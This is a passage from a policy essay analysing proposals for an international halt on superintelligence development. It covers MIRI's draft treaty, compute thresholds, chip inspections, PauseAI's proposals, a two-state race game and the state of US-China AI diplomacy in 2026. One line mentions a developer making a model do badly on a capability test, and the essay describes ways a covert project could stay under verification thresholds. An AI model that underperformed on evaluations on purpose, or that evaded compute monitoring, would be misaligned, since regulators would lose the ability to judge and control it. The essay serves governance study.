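The thresholds also apply to single runs, while algorithmic research consists of many small experiments. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches 10²² FLOP in about 100 seconds, so it could run hundreds of experiments a day without needing approval for any. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours limiting the computing power that companies spend on research. In his model, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing power for experiments. If AI multiplied labour tenfold, progress would speed up about 3.5 times with computing power fixed, or ten times if computing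 power also grew tenfold. In this model, a cap on research computing would slow progress considerably even if AI labour became very cheap. MIRI's draft has no such cap, though its monitors would already be at the data centres to enforce one.

A limit on capability would avoid the problem of falling thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set common limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms and more computation both reduce this loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a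 loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

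The timetable for registering clusters roughly follows how quickly each size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and must be registered by day 10. A cluster of 100 would take 117 days, and its deadline is day 100. The timetable gives 16-chip clusters until the second year, which conflicts with the 120 days in the draft's text. Better algorithms would shorten the time that clusters of any size could safely go unregistered.

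Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. They could use cameras and power meters, and repeat declared work to check it. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but still let finished models run, because training needs much faster connections. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, so this kind of constant surveillance has a precedent.

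Remote checking is less developed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features built into chips would need two to five years of development before they could resist a capable government. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

Judging whether a finished model is doing harmless work is harder still, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges the difficulty. Its draft treaty lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is now out of date. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. According to Tadepalli,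 METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic also had reason to spend more on computing for experiments. The exact share is uncertain, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even at the lower figure, models that the treaty left running could do the research it bans. Scher and colleagues accept that such models would require more invasive controls, but their draft does not work out what those would be.

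To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and the number of people critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. These methods might well expose a large secret team. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. And as AI does more of the research, inspectors will learn less from tracking where human researchers work.

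### PauseAI and the conditional treaty

PauseAI (2024) proposed an agency similar to the IAEA that would approve deployments and any training run above a certain size, for example one billion parameters. Its proposed treaty would ban general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters, took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

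PauseAI's ban starts at ten times MIRI's limit, but its approval rule covers much smaller models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That run would need approval from PauseAI's agency, while MIRI's draft would not even require a report.

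In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) revised the proposal. It replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and called for a faster treaty process that no single country could veto. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit based on a test score gets stricter as algorithms improve, because smaller models can reach the score. But the agency would still have to predict the score before training, and a developer could try to make a model do badly on the test.

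In its April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) names the body the International AI Safety Agency and would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of superhuman AI, even if the system is safe. The coalition could also object to the system's instructions or values. This addresses who would control a safe superintelligence, a question that technical safety tests leave open. PauseAI Global (2026) says the movement wants a pause only until binding international safety standards are in place, not a permanent stop. The 2024 and 2025 texts set a stricter condition, that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment is never solved.

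Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development would pause only if government AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, proposes audits for developers who exceed a compute threshold.

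A conditional treaty would suit a government that thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely, because the government would give up little until the institutes found evidence of danger. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so the institutes might act too late. Once developers had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and more chips would be in circulation. The treaty could reduce this problem by building up chip monitoring from the start. Without that monitoring, the institutes couldn't verify a pause they ordered.

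### Objections to a halt

Critics doubt that any treaty could contain knowledge that has already spread. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop the technology. It cites the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, although rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. This is a strong argument against trying to recall existing capabilities, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, which leaves current models available and aims to stop the training of better ones.

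A secret project is a more direct threat. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 100,000 of these chips were connected, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Such a site would be visible, and if a government split the chips into hidden clusters of 100, each run would take months. Scher and colleagues concede that covert projects might survive. National leaders might then have to choose between tolerating that danger and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

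A halt would also give up some of AI's benefits. MIRI's proposal would allow today's systems and narrow ones but ban better general-purpose models, even those used mainly by doctors or scientists. The size of the loss depends on how much of AI's future value requires general-purpose systems, which Scher and colleagues don't estimate.

The research ban would be the most intrusive part of the treaty for scientists. Its main American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it. Whether that doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The ban would also affect safety researchers, since a better understanding of how models work can help people train stronger ones. MIRI would let the technical body decide which research to ban, giving it great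 power over a scientific field.

Governments could abuse these powers and the tracking of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous for freedom, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is distant has less reason to accept surveillance now to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

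The clause on force could itself start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act against dangerous AI development anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and limit abuse. The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids retaliation against a lawful one. But the attacker would be the first to judge the evidence, and could later use its place on the Executive Council to block a finding against itself. MIRI's precedents include the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. The threat of force is therefore plausible against a small country but hardly plausible against China or the United States, whose compliance matters most.

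Governments would also want to know how the halt ends. MIRI suggests several conditions: an alignment field with years of proven success, expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. It leaves the details open. Finke found no exit criteria of this kind in the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed, and none of the conditions he considered for AI scored high on both accuracy and ease of verification. For example, a date is easy to verify but is weak evidence of safety, and progress in safety research is better evidence but harder to judge.

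Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct, so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's proposal requires 12 months' notice, to give the other members time to ensure that a departing country's chips are removed or disabled. If experts never agreed, Finke's agreement would eventually lapse. MIRI's has no end date, and either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them.

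## Getting states to join

MIRI's agreement and Finke's would both need the United States and China to join, and neither would sign unless it preferred a joint halt to continuing the race. Its preference depends mostly on how dangerous its leaders believe the race to be, as a small invented game shows.

### Two states and a race

States A and B each choose between racing towards superintelligence and halting. If only one races, it gets a decisive lead, worth 4 points, and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both halt and 2 if both race. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by racing than by halting (4 instead of 3 if B halts, 2 instead of 1 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by halting.

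Now suppose both governments come to believe that superintelligence might destroy both countries, whoever builds it, and they value the expected loss at 3 points. Each then loses 3 points whenever anyone races:

| Choices | Payoffs without the danger (A, B) | Payoffs with the danger (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B halts | 4, 1 | 1, −2 |
| A halts, B races | 1, 4 | −2, 1 |
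| Both race | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by halting if B halts. But if B races, A should race too, because the danger exists anyway and by halting A would also lose the competition. Each government wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will halt with probability p, halting is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth p − (1 − p). Halting is better if p is above one third. More generally, if the expected loss is c points, halting is better when p is above 1/c. A government that puts the loss at 10 points will halt if it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to halt. One that puts the loss below 1 point will race even if it is certain the other side will halt.

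Inspections can supply this trust. They could even hold together a treaty between governments that see no danger, if the inspectors were good enough. Suppose they catch a secret race with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing again. For a government that expects no loss from the danger, cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 2d points, which is less than the 3 points for complying only if d is above one half.

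The game assumes, as MIRI does, that one racer is as dangerous as two. If each racer adds a separate 1.5 points of expected loss, A does better by halting even when B races (−0.5 points, compared with −1 for racing too), so a frightened government would stop without any treaty. But if A trusts its own developers and fears only B's, racing alone is still worth 4 points to A, and the danger from B gives A a reason to try to win the race.

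Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for a halt today, but expect it would develop if leaders understood the danger. In the game, that happens only if both governments see the danger, each believes the other sees it, and neither thinks it can escape the danger by winning. The events of 2026 partly test this expectation.

### Standards, slower development or a halt

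In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei and Altman mostly asked governments for common standards, which would let development continue. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. Both said their companies would slow down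 if safety required it, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since the first calls for pacing. That may be hypocrisy, but it is also how frightened competitors behave in the game when they doubt that the others will stop.

The American government opposes both a slowdown and global rules. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global structures. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

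Reports differ on what Trump said next. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules could still accept strict American ones.

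China's government speaks more warmly of international rules. In July Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he called for coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet,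 according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

None of these Chinese statements includes a call for developers to slow down. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models. Anyone can download such models, so promoting them is hard to reconcile with a halt.

Most other governments that want action are also asking for standards. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek a single global set of standards. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and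 shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Guterres asked for a global framework on 23 November. In September he had gone somewhat further by calling for "responsible pacing", though not for a halt.

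Support for a halt comes mainly from campaigners and a few legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders and colleagues introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unless other countries followed, the United States would be halting alone, which is the worst outcome in the game. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign by December 2025, according to the Guardian, but they were asking for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and may not all support a ban.

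In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, calls for licensing, liability for companies and executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. He wants each country to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country could do that without waiting for the United States or China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

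The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' official texts are nearly identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

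It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese foreign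 ministry's account, as EconoTimes summarises it, describes no specific safety mechanism.

That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

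These agreements are useful for avoiding an accidental war, but they do little to support a halt. Neither side can learn from an accident-reporting channel whether the other is secretly racing, and exchanging testing methods falls well short of the advance notice of large training runs in MIRI's staged plan.

An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason to agree is that Washington and Moscow signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when neither expected to win the arms race, whereas the American government now thinks it is winning. If state A expects to come out ahead when both race, it may value that outcome at 3.5 points instead of 2, which is more than the 3 points it would get from a joint halt. Only fear of catastrophe would then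 make A prefer the halt, but Trump "continues to call AI fears a 'hoax'", according to an ABC News headline.

MIRI's claim about political will has not had a fair test, because the American president does not believe in the danger. But there is some evidence against its simplest version. AI executives say they understand the danger but are still racing. Bessent's argument also shows how an official can take the threat from a rival's AI seriously and conclude that his own country should go faster. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody, American or Chinese, knows how to build superintelligence safely. Leaders would have to accept that specific claim, not just that AI is dangerous.

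### Whether treaties work

Governments that signed an AI treaty might still not change their behaviour. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 article in the journal PNAS by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters and security mostly failed to achieve their aims, while those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

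This is a problem for pledges like the Paris Call. Proposals with penalties, such as the IAIO's trade bans or MIRI's sanctions, might work better. In the version of the game without any danger, a penalty of more than 1 point on any state that races makes halting the better choice whatever the other state does. Governments could then keep the agreement even if they disagreed completely about the risk.

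But the success of trade treaties may not carry over to a safety treaty with trade penalties. Members of a trade treaty gain access to each other's markets and can withdraw their own concessions if cheated, whereas a halt asks the leading states to give up something they want. Governments that accept strict enforcement may also be those that planned to comply anyway, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. And Hoffman and colleagues estimate average effects over many countries. A pollution treaty can do some good by raising average compliance, but a halt could fail because of one determined violator. Their results are a good reason to distrust an AI treaty without enforcement, but they can't show that enforcement would make the United States or China comply.

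Even so, international lawyers have begun to press for binding rules. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was once the US State Department's chief lawyer. American law makes the task harder, because a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some agreements alone, but the next president can usually abandon them. That would give China reason to doubt that an American halt would last.

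### A small club or every country

Governments that want rules on advanced AI could start with a few willing states or try to include everyone from the beginning. A small group can agree on stricter rules faster, then use access to its market to draw others in. The Montreal Protocol grew this way. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and it restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined.

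The United States, however, was a leading producer of those chemicals and signed at the start. An AI club without the United States and China would cover only a small part of frontier development. Its power would come from its members' customers and their place in the chip supply chain, and using it would risk American or Chinese retaliation. A club that included the United States but excluded China would control much more, but Beijing would probably see it as an alliance against China. Fu Cong warned the Security Council against countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and making others choose sides.

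Universal bodies avoid that accusation, but they move slowly. In 2024, all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments to cooperate on AI. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Governments can next review the dialogue and the UN's scientific panel in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps give them more power. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, told Stokel-Walker that the recent warnings were unlikely to change anything materially at the UN in the short run. He called persuading the American government to invest in the UN "an extremely uphill task".

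MIRI proposes starting with the two superpowers and bringing in other countries later. This makes sense for a halt, because an agreement among 190 countries that left out either superpower would achieve little. Incident reporting benefits more from broad membership, since an AI failure may first appear in any country. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggests that the UN focus on detecting incidents and sharing information about them.

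A single institution may be unrealistic. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, argues that several overlapping bodies are more likely than one. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. Developments since then support the paper's prediction. The UN has a panel and a dialogue, the United States and China have their own channel, France has the Paris Call, and Britain wants to use the G20.

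A patchwork of agreements can handle standards fairly well, because if one forum fails, the others keep working. But governments can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements. Gaps would be dangerous for a halt to AI development, since a developer outside every binding agreement could continue. Several treaties could still be enough if together they covered all the large chip clusters.

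### Countries without frontier AI

A halt that two superpowers design and run would bind more than a hundred countries that had little say in it. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. She said the UN can keep the rest of the world from being merely "the track that the AI race is run on".

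The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how resentment of unequal rules can keep a country out. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India called this discriminatory, refused to join and built its own nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft agreement is fairer in one respect, since the limits on AI training would apply to the United States and China as well. But either of them could block a decision in the Executive Council, while a country like Kenya or Brazil could not. Existing models would also keep running, so the countries with the best ones would keep their advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

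Some governments may also expect to gain more from fast progress than they would lose. A country with few doctors could benefit greatly from better medical AI, and it has no lead in AI to protect. Advocates of a halt can reply that such a country would also suffer in any catastrophe, without having had a vote on whether to run the risk. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, made a similar appeal at the UN, warning that today's hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

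That is a strong argument for including such countries, but how much power they should have is a separate question. If every member had a veto, the organisation could hardly respond to a new training method in time. The IAEA gives each member a vote in an annual conference but leaves most decisions to a board of 35, with seats for every region. An AI body could copy this, but the United States and China would then have to accept that other countries might outvote them on their most valuable technology.
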